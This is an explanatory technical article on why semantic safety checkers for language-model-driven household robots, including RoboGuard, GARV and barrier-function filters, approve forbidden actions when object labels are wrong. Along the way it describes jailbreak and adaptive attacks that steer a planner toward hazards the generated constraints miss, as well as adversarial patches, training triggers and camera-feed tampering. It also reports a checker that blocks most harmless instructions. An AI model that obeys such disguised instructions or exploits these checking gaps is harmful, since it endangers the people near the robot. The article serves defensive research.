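# How object-recognition errors let a robot's safety rules approve forbidden actions

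## How a rule about dangerous objects comes to depend on labels

Robots that work near people have long run software that keeps them from colliding with things, falling over or pressing too hard. Engineers define this kind of safety by positions, speeds and forces. A household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language needs further rules, because it can do harm with a slow and perfectly controlled movement. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic safety" for avoiding this kind of harm. Its examples of such harm include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old.

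"Never hand a knife to a child" is a hazard-based rule, meaning that it forbids an action because of what the objects or people involved are. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter that works only with physical constraints cannot infer that a knife handover is dangerous. The checker, the component that permits, changes or refuses a proposed plan or motion, needs information identifying the object in the gripper as a knife and the person reaching for it as a child. In many current designs, this information arrives as labels, the names that a recognition system gives to objects and people in view.

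Such rules already exist in plain language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes a machine-written rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being, and uses a language model to check for violations. *AutoRT* (2024) describes an earlier system that used a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text, scores or box coordinates. The VLM described the scene in words, and a language model then proposed tasks under rules that discouraged handling sharp objects. The language model had only the description to go on, so it could not apply those rules to an object the description left out.

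### From the camera image to the verdict

The closest published match to the knife rule comes from Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, who wrote it in formal logic as "Child and (isNear some SharpObject)". A situation is unsafe if it contains a child with a sharp object nearby:

$$\text{unsafe} \iff \exists x\,\exists y:\ \text{Child}(x) \wedge \text{SharpObject}(y) \wedge \text{Near}(x,y)$$

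In their system, a plan to hand over a knife would pass through these steps:

1. A VLM receives the camera image with a list of categories to look for, and returns a box and a category for each object it finds.
2. The VLM receives a cropped picture of each object and returns its material and state. The knife is now "knife, metal".
3. The VLM receives the list of labels with the image and returns relations between them, such as "knife on counter".
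4. A program turns the answers into a scene graph, a list of labelled objects and places with the relations between them. Stored background knowledge adds that a knife is a sharp object.
5. The checker copies the graph, applies the effect of each planned action to the copy, and runs a logical reasoner on the result. After the handover, the copy has the knife next to the child. The condition holds and the verdict is "unsafe".

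If no listed object or person meets an unsafe condition, the verdict is "safe". A third verdict, "unknown", makes the robot ask its user for a missing fact.

No step after the third uses the image. The reasoner has only the graph, so if the graph is wrong, it can reason correctly and still approve a forbidden action.

Other designs also depend on labels, without using formal logic. In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict risks. To reduce the model's workload, they remove the outlines and box coordinates from the scene graph and keep the names and relations. RoboGuard, the plan checker in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), likewise works from named objects. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues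 (2026) correct the robot's motion instead of its plan. A vision-language model names pairs of objects that should not come together, and a second model finds them in the image so that the robot can steer around the danger zone.

The graph can keep a record of an object, such as a power strip, that the robot saw a minute ago and can no longer see. In simulated household tasks with a single forward-facing camera, the system of Li and colleagues completed 59% of tasks safely, against 21% for a version that judged risk from the current images without the graph. But the graph also keeps mistakes. When the robot sees an object again, the newest label replaces the old one, so a knife that was labeled correctly at first can end up labeled a spatula. The software also deletes any object whose box does not overlap well enough with the outlines drawn by a separate segmentation model.

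### How a detector names a region

Many robots get their labels from an open-vocabulary detector, a model that finds and names objects using whatever list of words, called the query list, it is given at run time. In the common two-stage design, which *InterHier* (2026) summarises, one network first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object. The detector then turns each region and each word in the query list into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Training makes the embeddings for a picture of a dog and the word "dog" point in similar directions.

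To name a region, the detector measures the angle between its embedding *v* and the embedding *t* of each query word *i*. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, set out the usual procedure, which takes the word with the highest similarity and can add a threshold θ:

$$s_i=\cos(v,t_i)=\frac{v\cdot t_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_i\rVert},\qquad \text{label}=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i s_i & \text{if } \max_i s_i\ge\theta\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

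Suppose a kitchen knife lies at an angle that hides most of its edge. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.25.

| Query word | Similarity (invented) | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| spatula | 0.31 | 88% |
| knife | 0.29 | 12% |
| spoon | 0.24 | under 1% |
| cup | 0.11 | under 1% |

The detector labels the region "spatula". "Knife" also cleared the threshold and scored only 0.02 lower, but a checker that receives only the winning label doesn't have that information. The last column shows why a confidence figure may not help either. Many detectors, as in *Unveiling the Unknown* (2026), convert similarities into probabilities by dividing them by a small constant, the temperature, before comparing them. With a temperature of 0.01, also chosen for illustration, a margin of 0.02 becomes odds of about seven to one in favor of "spatula".

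The threshold causes a different error. If the knife lay half under a cloth and its best score was 0.21, the detector would report nothing. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) measured how scores vary in three widely used detectors, whose scores are not raw cosines because they pass the similarity through a further learned layer. In one of them, Grounding DINO, objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels had an average score of 0.18, and objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels averaged 0.52. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore discard many small objects that the detector had located correctly. Scores also depended on the wording of the query. With the image held fixed, the average score fell from 0.40 for a specific name such as "a dog" to 0.19 for "an object". Soon and Hsieh did not test "sharp object", but the result gives some reason to search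 for knives and scissors by name even if the rule covers all sharp objects.

Lowering the threshold recovers some of the lost objects but also produces more false detections. The knife in the table is still mislabeled, because "spatula" still has the higher score.

Some newer models score each word separately instead of choosing the best match from a list. The model in *SAM 3* (2025) takes one concept at a time and multiplies two scores, one for whether the concept appears in the image and one for how well a particular region fits it. A knife can then match both "knife" and "spatula", and the robot's designers have to decide how to handle that. These systems usually still apply a cut-off to the score. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) sets it at 0.20 and treats a class with nothing above that as absent. In the same paper,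 SAM 3 returned nothing when the query was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, although the class name alone worked. The choice of cut-off can matter most for detecting people. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), keeping SAM 3's cut-off low raised average precision, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.067 for pedestrians and 0.010 for cars.

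### What each error does to the rule

A checker can fail by permitting a forbidden action (a wrong approval) or blocking a harmless one (a wrong refusal). Papers often call these errors false negatives and false positives, but the usage varies. Wu and colleagues count an unsafe task that the checker approves as a false positive, while *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) counts it as a false negative. The table applies the condition "a child with a sharp object nearby" to five recognition errors.

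| Error | Wrong approval | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard missed | A knife lies in a basket. The graph lists only the basket, and the robot may pass it to the child. | Only from the opposite error: the graph lists a knife that does not exist. |
| Hazard renamed | The knife appears as "spatula". | A spatula appears as "knife". |
| Person missed | The robot may put the knife down beside a child whom the graph does not list. | Only from the opposite error: a child in a photograph counts as a child in the room. |
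| Child named as an adult or a doll | The robot may hand the knife to the "adult" or leave it by the "doll". | An adult or a doll appears as "child". |
| Right label, wrong place | The graph puts the child across the room, so the knife does not count as near. | The graph puts a distant child beside the knife. |

The pattern follows from the rule's condition, which joins three facts with "and" and contains no "not". If the robot misses an object or a person, the missing fact can turn a refusal into an approval, but never the reverse. A rule that permitted knife handovers only to a recognised adult would instead refuse an allowed handover if the robot failed to recognise the adult.

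A correct label can also fail to match the rule. Wu and colleagues note that a VLM may use a synonym that the software does not connect to the class named in the rule. The software could then fail to apply a rule about sharp objects to a correctly recognised "cleaver", as it does with a renamed knife.

Wu and colleagues chose a form of logic that treats an unstated fact as unknown, whereas many planning languages treat it as false and so assume that an undetected object is absent. This helps when the graph lists a spray bottle but not its contents, because the checker can request that information. It helps much less when a knife is missing from the graph altogether. Their published procedure returns "safe" whenever no listed item meets an unsafe condition, and they accept that the verifier is "blind" to an overlooked hazard. In one test they deleted a knife from the graph, and the system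 never went ahead with a hazardous plan. But the task was to slice a tomato, which needs a knife, so its absence was bound to be noticed. If the task were to pass a child a basket with an undetected knife inside, nothing in the plan would reveal the knife.

A safety rule can be adjusted to compensate for some errors in an object's estimated position. *Decision-Level Error Attribution* studies a stationary robot that must stop when a pedestrian comes too close, and compares measuring the full distance across the floor with measuring only the sideways part of it. The sideways distance is never larger than the full distance, so using it stops the robot in every case where the full distance would, and in some others. Given the same position estimates, it therefore produces no more wrong approvals and no fewer wrong refusals. Neither measure helps when the tracker misses the person, because there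 is no position to measure from, so the paper calculates its error rates both over all samples and over only those in which the tracker found someone.

### Recognition errors and reasoning errors

In all the cases above, the checker has wrong or missing information. In a reasoning error, the labels are right but the checker still fails to detect the danger. The practical way to tell the two kinds of error apart is to supply correct labels and see whether the verdict improves.

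In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran 210 simulated kitchen tasks with scene graphs that a person had corrected by hand. With the full set of rules, none of the final plans contained a hazardous action. When the researchers left out their own common-sense rules and kept only those a language model had drafted from safety documents, 11.0% of plans did, compared with 11.9% for the planner with no checker. Correct labels therefore did little to prevent hazardous plans when the relevant rules were missing.

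The test that produced the perfect score had no wrong labels, so the score does not show how the system handles them. In a separate test on 30 scenes, the system's own labels reached an accuracy of 76.3% against the simulator's list of objects, and a version that began with an open-vocabulary detector reached 35.8%. This measure counts both missed and invented objects as errors, and does not show how many of the missed objects were dangerous. The simulator has no child figures, so Wu and colleagues could illustrate the child-and-knife rule only with an AI-generated picture.

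In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of their system, CORE, by cause. CORE uses a vision-language model (VLM) to decide from the camera image which areas a robot should avoid, and a second model to find those areas. In simulation, 3 of 60 runs failed. In two of them the VLM did not produce the right constraint in time, and in the third the system failed to locate things correctly. On a real four-legged robot, 4 of 30 runs failed, one because of an overcautious constraint and the others because of misdetected objects and misplaced constraints. No failure in either setting came from the last stage, which enforces the constraints. Recognition seems to have been the larger problem outside simulation, though four failures are too few to establish a rate.

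When one model both recognises objects and applies the safety rule, it can be hard to tell which step failed. If a VLM does not mention a row of traffic cones, it may have failed to detect them or failed to treat them as a barrier, and its answer would look the same in both cases. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows which error occurred. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports answers in which a VLM acknowledged that an object was extremely close but withheld a collision verdict because nothing looked bent or displaced, which is a reasoning error. In other answers, the model wrongly described a person and robot as moving towards each other, and then reported the wrong kind of risk. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its scoring by counting the hazards a model fails to report and separately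 analysing unsafe actions that follow after it has recognised the hazard.

### Accidental and deliberate errors

Poor light, an odd angle or a knock to the camera can corrupt a label or a position without anyone intending it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera mount has shifted after an impact. The software places an obstacle farther away than it is, so the planner picks a route that passes too close. A collision monitor that uses the same position estimate may accept the route too. A second camera or a proximity sensor could catch the error if it does not share the fault. Similarly, if the planner and the checker both use the mistaken label "spatula", the check adds no protection against that mistake.

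Other errors are deliberate. An attacker can put printed words or specially designed patches in view of the camera, or plant a hidden trigger in the model during training. Sinha and colleagues also describe an attacker who intercepts the camera feed and edits out warning signs. Whether the error is accidental or deliberate, the checker receives a graph with a wrong or missing entry, so the table of errors still applies. The two kinds of error differ in how often they fall where they do harm. Testers can estimate the rate of accidental errors from ordinary scenes, where most wrong labels concern objects that no rule covers, but an attacker can target an object that a rule does cover, such as a knife.

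## RoboGuard: a plan checker that reads a list of named objects

RoboGuard checks plans that a large language model (LLM) writes for a robot. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, by a team at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, describes the system. RoboGuard is mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get around a language model's safety training, such as a harmful request presented as part of a film script. An LLM writes the safety constraints and a separate program enforces them, so the effect of a wrong object label is fairly easy to trace.

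### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Before deployment, the robot's operators supply general safety rules and a description of what the robot can do. While the robot works, RoboGuard repeats three steps:

1. It receives the robot's scene graph as text in JSON, a common data format. On the team's real robot, the object names came from the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO.
2. An LLM reads the rules, the robot's abilities and the scene graph, and writes constraints for this particular scene.
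3. A program tests the proposed plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the program looks for a plan that obeys them all and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

The LLM in the second step, which the developers call the "root-of-trust" LLM, never receives the user's instruction, so a jailbreak in the instruction cannot reach it. But it does read the scene graph, so anyone who can change the detector's label for an object can change this LLM's input.

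The constraints are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. **G** *p* means that *p* holds at every step, **F** *p* that it holds at some step, and *p* **U** *q* that *p* holds at each step until *q* becomes true. "Stay out of the laboratory until you have visited the checkpoint" would be ¬laboratory **U** checkpoint, which also requires the robot to reach the checkpoint eventually. One of the constraints printed in the paper is `G(!inspect(knife_1))`, where the exclamation mark means "not". It forbids the robot to inspect the object named knife_1 at any point in the plan. If *w*ᵢ is the set of actions at step *i* of a plan *w*, then:

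$$w\models\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{inspect}(\text{knife\_1})\iff \text{inspect}(\text{knife\_1})\notin w_i\ \text{for every step } i$$

To apply a constraint, the program turns it into an automaton, a machine that reads the plan one action at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton for this constraint has two states. It starts in the accepting state and stays there until it reads `inspect(knife_1)`, which moves it permanently to the rejecting state. It matches names in the plan against names in the constraint and needs no information about what a knife is.

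### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem III.2 in the paper concerns the third step. Let φ_safe stand for all the constraints that the LLM generated and π for the plan that RoboGuard returns. The theorem states that π obeys every generated constraint, and that it follows the user's preferences as closely as those constraints allow:

$$\pi\models\varphi_{\text{safe}}$$

The developers add that the guarantee depends on the generated specification. Concluding that the robot will act safely also requires that the constraints rule out every harmful plan in the scene the graph describes, and that the graph match the real scene. A reasoning error by the LLM violates the first condition, and a wrong label violates the second. The theorem remains true in both cases because it covers only whether the plan satisfies the constraints the LLM wrote.

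### The same object under two names

RoboGuard's standard set of actions does not include picking things up. The researchers behind *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on robots and defences against them, added actions for picking up and placing objects when they tested it. With those actions, RoboGuard could apply a version of the knife rule. Suppose a user tells the robot to take the utensil on the counter to the child at the table. The utensil is a knife, and it is the only object on the counter. A simplified scene graph would look like this:

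```
{"objects": ["knife_1", "child_1"],
 "regions": ["counter_1", "table_1"],
 "object_connections": [["knife_1", "counter_1"], ["child_1", "table_1"]],
 "region_connections": [["counter_1", "table_1"]]}
```

The table shows two runs of this invented example through RoboGuard. In the second run, the detector names the knife "spatula" and everything else is the same.

| Stage | The graph lists knife_1 | The graph lists spatula_1 |
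|---|---|---|
| Constraints from the LLM | `G(!pickup(knife_1))`, because a knife could injure the child | None for this object |
| Plan from the robot's planner | `goto(counter_1)`, `pickup(knife_1)`, `goto(table_1)`, `place(knife_1)` | `goto(counter_1)`, `pickup(spatula_1)`, `goto(table_1)`, `place(spatula_1)` |
| Automaton | Enters the rejecting state at the second action | Stays in the accepting state |
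| Verdict | Refusal | Approval, and the robot takes the knife to the child |

The constraint disappears at the first stage. The LLM had no reason to forbid picking up a spatula, the planner correctly identified the only utensil on the counter, and the automaton correctly found no violation. A simplified formula shows why the theorem still holds. Suppose the LLM forbids picking up any object whose name belongs to a set *H* of dangerous things:

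$$\varphi_{\text{safe}}=\bigwedge_{o\,\in\,\text{graph},\ \text{name}(o)\,\in\,H}\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{pickup}(o)$$

If "knife" is in *H* and "spatula" is not, the first graph produces one constraint and the second produces none. Every plan satisfies an empty list of constraints, so the plan in the right-hand column meets the theorem's definition of "safe".

For actions aimed at the object itself, mislabeling the object can be worse than missing it. If the detector had missed the knife, the planner would have had no name to put in a `pickup` command. Because the knife is labeled "spatula", the planner can use it in a command and the rule doesn't apply. Missing a person doesn't offer the same protection, because the robot can harm a child without naming the child in its plan.

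A logical reasoner can find some wrong entries without looking at the scene, because they create a contradiction. Wu and colleagues, whose logic-based checker appeared in the previous section, edited the graph in a microwave task so that one plate was both plastic and metallic. Their system detected the problem and did not produce a hazardous plan. But an entry for a spatula on a kitchen counter contradicts nothing, so the reasoner would need a second source of information, such as another detector, to find the mistake.

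An experiment with a different checker made the opposite change, labeling a harmless object as dangerous. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes software that turns a robot's object map into a simulation, runs the plan there, and gives an LLM "judge" a list of what changed. To recreate a known jailbreak without a real bomb, the researchers placed a plastic toy in the room and changed its label in the map to "bomb". The user's request described the bomb as a film prop that would only make a sound. The judge still rated the plan unsafe because it would leave an active bomb on a laptop. In another scene, it kept flagging the use of a knife near a person when the prompt claimed that the knife was foam.

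Giving the map priority over the user's words is a good defence against a lying user, but it makes the verdict depend on the label even when the label is false, as it was for the toy. Gauthier and colleagues explicitly assume that users cannot tamper with the judge or with the model that labels the objects. They did not test the dangerous case, in which a real hazard has a harmless label.

### Results with correct labels

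The RoboGuard team tested seven harmful behaviours, including harming people and blocking emergency exits, with 210 evaluations for each attack. Unsafe plans went ahead in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The team also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the instruction to defeat the checker. The strongest, a white-box attack in which the attacker had inside information about RoboGuard, succeeded in 5.2% of cases. The team reports that the checker did not reduce performance on safe plans.

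In the simulated tests, the experimenters supplied randomised scene graphs, which tested whether the LLM could adapt general rules to unfamiliar scenes. The objects in these graphs had the names the experimenters gave them, so the tests did not cover wrong labels. The drop from 92.3% to 2.3% therefore measures protection against malicious instructions when the robot's information about the scene is correct.

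The team also ran trials on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot made by Clearpath. In these trials the object names came from a working detector, so recognition errors were possible. The trials showed that the system could run on a real robot, but they were not designed to measure how often a wrong name changes RoboGuard's verdict.

In one of these trials, RoboGuard had no relevant constraint until the robot added a person to its map. RoboGuard then generated a constraint and applied it, as intended. It rereads the scene graph as the robot moves because a plan that is harmless in an empty room may be dangerous in an occupied one. But the new constraint depended on the person being listed in the graph, so if the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would have kept using the constraints for an empty room.

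The developers acknowledge that their method is limited by its need for an accurate world model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the point and adds that the safety rules must be complete. CORE, a later system by Ravichandran and colleagues, works without a supplied scene graph and enforces the constraints with a barrier-function filter, which corrects the robot's motion.

RoboGuard needs a scene graph, but *RoboJailBench* had only images, so it used a vision-language model to write a scene graph in JSON for each one. It also patched RoboGuard, because the LLM sometimes wrote LTL with syntax errors that could crash the software. A failure in such a test could come from a wrong label, a badly chosen constraint or one with a syntax error, and the overall score would not show which.

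### Tests by other researchers

Two comparisons from October 2026 found higher failure rates than the original paper did. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six checkers in a household simulator on 300 unsafe instructions disguised with five jailbreak methods. The instructions covered ten kinds of hazard, such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2026) compared RoboGuard with SafePlan and the paper's own system, RuleGraph. It used 70 attacks based on the RoboGuard paper and a new set of 97 long instructions, called Compound, most of which hide one harmful request among several legitimate ones.

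| Test | Harmful outcomes without a checker | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, seven behaviours | 92.3% | 2.3% (5.2% under the strongest adaptive attack) |
| Taheri and colleagues, 70 attacks | 98.57% | 5.71% (10.00% under an adaptive attack) |
| Taheri and colleagues, Compound | 100% | 9.28% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o as planner | 47.74% | 23.85% |
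| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner | 41.91% | 23.70% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the simulated robot caused the harm, so an incompetent plan counted as a failed attack, whereas Taheri and colleagues judged the final plan. Their percentages also rest on small numbers, since 5.71% of 70 attacks is four and 10.00% is seven.

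Wang and colleagues also measured how often a checker never intervened during an unsafe task, which was 82.05% of cases for RoboGuard with the GPT-4o planner. They attribute the much lower rate of actual harm to RoboGuard's ability to have a rejected plan rewritten, but that can only be part of the explanation. By their definition, RoboGuard intervened in about 18% of unsafe tasks, yet the rate of harm fell by about 24 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it intervened in about 7% and the rate fell by 18 points. Either something other than RoboGuard's interventions reduced the harm, or the measure missed some interventions.

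A checker can also lower the rate of harm by blocking too many instructions. RoboSafe, which tests each action just before the robot carries it out, had the lowest rate of harm in the same study, at 5.75% with the GPT-4o planner. It also blocked 91% of harmless instructions, which would make a household robot close to useless. RoboGuard blocked only 3.34% of them with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner.

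RoboGuard's processing time is also a concern, averaging 7.59 seconds per task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to writing the constraints for each scene. If a child walks into view during that time and the robot does not wait, it will act on constraints written before the child appeared. The delay would remain even if the detector recognised the child immediately.

### Faulty constraints

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests to a faulty LTL specification. One instruction was to leave an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's LLM wrote `G(!switchoff(oven))`, which forbids turning the oven off. The automaton then accepted a plan that created a fire hazard, because the plan satisfied that specification.

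Another instruction was to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and move it. The LLM wrote a rule against switching the detector off but none against unplugging it. It also wrote a rule requiring the detector to end up on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. In both examples the object was named correctly, but the LLM wrote the wrong rule about it. Better object recognition would not have prevented these reasoning errors.

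The finding shows that when the labels are right, RoboGuard's weak point is the step where an LLM writes the constraints, because nothing checks them. It doesn't show that reasoning errors are more common than label errors. In the Compound set, the researchers themselves added the hazardous objects to the scenes, so those objects had the right names. The scene graph for the other 70 attacks came from the Jackal's mapping software and could have contained mistakes. But an LLM and human reviewers scored the plans, and a plan to pick up "spatula_1" would probably have looked harmless to them as well.

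The adaptive attack exploited the same weakness. After each attempt, the attacker received the generated constraints and the verdict on each action, and could steer the next instruction towards a hazard that the constraints did not cover. This raised RoboGuard's failure rate on the 70 attacks from 5.71% to 10.00%. The problem was not confined to one LLM, as the failure rate was also 10.00% when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and used the ordinary attack.

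RuleGraph reduces reasoning errors by dividing the work into stages. It writes short rules in plain language, judges each part of the instruction separately, makes a plan for each relevant rule, and then merges the plans. A separate LLM judge checks the result of each stage. No attack, including the adaptive one, succeeded against RuleGraph in either set. It also handled 83.51% of the Compound instructions correctly, compared with 16.49% for RoboGuard, which accepts or rejects an instruction as a whole. It refused none of the 40 entirely harmless instructions.

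However, more stages would not restore a missing label. RuleGraph starts from the same kind of symbolic description of the scene and writes rules for families of named objects. The paper's example is a rule against touching a person while holding "knife_X", which covers knife_1 and knife_2. The rule would not cover a knife listed as spatula_1. The later judges use the same description, so they would have no independent evidence that the object is a knife.

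### Hazards between the listed steps

A plan checker can also approve a forbidden action when the labels and the constraints are both correct. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in RoboGuard for commands that leave out part of what the robot will do. In one of the paper's maps, the only route to a laboratory runs through a construction area that the robot must not enter. RoboGuard's LLM wrote the right constraint, which forbids `goto` for the construction area, but the plan contained only `goto(laboratory)`. The automaton found no forbidden command and accepted a plan that would take the robot through the construction area.

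They ran 14 cases with RoboGuard and a planner called SPINE, using fixed maps and no physical robot. RoboGuard produced the intended constraint for every map. Five cases ended in errors because the two programs used different formats for the `inspect` command. Of the other nine, RoboGuard wrongly approved two plans, correctly refused two and correctly approved five. Taheri and colleagues could not have found this problem in their Compound set, because its walking action puts the robot directly at its destination.

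GARV deals with the problem by expanding each command before checking it. It needs an "action contract", which lists the routes and side effects that each command may produce. The software then follows every permitted route through the map while running the safety automaton alongside it. It keeps track of three things: the robot's location, the automaton's state and the current position in the plan. For a map with |*V*| locations, an automaton with |*Q*| states and a plan of *m* actions, the number of combinations is at most:

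$$|V|\,|Q|\,(m+1)$$

A map with 100 locations, a two-state automaton and a three-action plan would give at most 800 combinations, which a computer can search quickly. If no route breaks the rule, GARV issues a certificate. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks the rule or, if the robot can be made to follow a chosen route, the shortest safe alternative. In 28 constructed test cases, expanding the commands exposed all 12 hidden hazards without causing any of the 14 safe plans to fail. The check took an average of 0.69 milliseconds on the expanded plans and 0.54 on the originals, not counting the time spent expanding the commands.

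GARV's certificates are conditional in the same way as RoboGuard's theorem. Das and colleagues prove that a certified plan obeys the safety rule on every route in the contract if the contract includes everything the robot might do and the automaton recognises every violation. They note that a missing connection or an out-of-date map can invalidate a certificate, and they did not model perception errors. If the map labels the construction area as a hallway, nothing in the map prompts the LLM to write the constraint, and GARV will certify the route through the area.

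## Two motion filters: one that takes labels as true and one that allows for missed hazards

RoboGuard and GARV check the commands in a plan. A command such as "put the cup next to the laptop" doesn't specify the arm's path, so a robot could obey every rule about commands and still carry a full cup over the keyboard. A motion filter adjusts the movement itself. Many times a second, it takes the velocity requested by the robot's controller or a human operator and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot out of forbidden regions. The filter requires the locations of those regions, which for a hazard-based rule depend on what the objects are.

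### Control barrier functions

Many motion filters use a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out in full. Engineers choose a function *h* of the robot's state *x*, such as its position. The function is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The filter then accepts a command *u* only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

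where ḣ is the rate at which *h* would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Suppose *h* is the distance in metres to the nearest forbidden region, and α(*h*) = 0.25*h*. The robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is two metres away. At 0.4 metres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at the edge it is zero. The robot can always move away from the region or along its edge.

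If the requested command *u*₀ breaks the inequality, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that satisfies it:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Ames and colleagues' main theorem is that, under mild conditions on *h* and the controller, a robot that starts in the safe region and obeys the inequality never leaves it. If noise pushes the robot outside, *h* becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so the inequality forces the robot back.

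The theorem takes *h* as given. If *h* does not mark the space above a laptop as forbidden, a robot carrying water there satisfies the inequality the whole time.

### A filter that uses the nearest category name

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for a robot arm that creates these regions automatically. The system first builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images of a motionless scene. It divides each image into segments and computes an embedding for each segment using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words as comparable embeddings. It then merges segments that seem to show the same object from different angles, so that each object has a cloud of 3D points and an embedding.

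To name an object, the software compares the object's embedding with the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and picks the name with the highest cosine similarity. The published procedure has no threshold, so every object receives a name even if nothing on the list fits. The list includes "laptop", "book", "tray" and "person" but not "knife", "scissors" or "child". A knife on the counter would therefore get another name. A child could be labeled "person" at best, so the filter could keep a knife away from everyone but could not apply a rule that concerned only children. The object in the gripper avoids this problem because the system is given its identity and shape.

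A large language model, GPT-4o, then receives the names of the held object and one object in the scene, along with a short description of the setting. The system uses separate queries to check whether a particular spatial relation between the two objects is unsafe, whether the robot should be more cautious near the scene object, and whether it may rotate the held object. There are 12 possible relations, including "above", "under" and "around". For a cup of water and a laptop, the expected answers are that "above" is unsafe, that the robot should be cautious, and that it should keep the cup upright. The system asks about each relation several times and takes the majority answer. This reduces random variation in the model's answers, but it cannot correct a wrong object name, because every query contains the same one.

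To turn "above" into a forbidden volume, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. This shape is a column that the gripper must not enter while it holds the cup. Its equation gives a number *g* that is below 1 inside the column and above 1 outside it, so *h* = *g* − 1 is negative inside and positive outside, as the filter requires.

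Suppose the laptop is closed and the software labels it "book". The column would disappear if GPT-4o classified holding water above a book as safe. But in Brunke and colleagues' tests, the system generated a constraint for a cup of water near books, so the mislabeled laptop might keep its column, though for the wrong reason. "Tray" is a clearer example because people normally carry drinks on trays. The table assumes that GPT-4o classifies a tray as harmless.

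| Protection | What it depends on | Laptop named "laptop" | Laptop named "tray" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm does not hit the laptop | The laptop's 3D points | Kept | Kept |
| The cup does not pass above it | Its 3D points and its name | Kept | Lost |
| The arm slows down more near it | Its name | Kept | Lost |
| The cup stays upright | The held object | Kept | Kept |

Collision avoidance still works because the software bases it on the object's shape. Keeping the cup upright also makes a spill less likely. But the robot may now hold the water directly over the laptop, which the rule was meant to prevent.

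In this respect, a wrong name does less damage than a missed object, which would have neither a column nor a collision volume. But the collision volume is only as accurate as the 3D points. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes another barrier-function filter and lists noisy depth data among the causes of that filter's remaining collisions, because noise can make the fitted shapes too small or too large.

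Brunke and colleagues do not report how often their software names objects correctly. The nearest available figures are for *ConceptGraphs* (2023), the mapping method they followed for merging views. *ConceptGraphs* had three people judge each object's description and counted it as correct if at least two agreed. *OpenSplatGraph* (2026) later used the same measure and gave *ConceptGraphs* a score of 0.71, so about three descriptions in ten were wrong. A model wrote those descriptions as free text, and choosing the nearest name from a fixed list could be more or less accurate.

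### What the tests of the semantic filter measured

Brunke and colleagues first tested how well the language model, GPT-4o, generated constraints. They wrote a reference list of more than 50 constraints for various objects and scenes and compared the model's output with it. When they asked for one relation at a time, 60% of the constraints GPT-4o generated were on the list (precision), and it generated 99% of the constraints on the list (recall). When they asked for all the constraints at once, precision was 29% and recall was 78%.

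At the better rates, if 100 constraints were necessary, the system would generate 99 of them and about 66 unnecessary ones. The robot would make some needless detours but would miss very few hazards. However, the team adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on the validation data, so performance may be worse in new scenes. The test also covered only how well the system generates constraints, so it does not show what happens when the mapping software supplies a wrong name.

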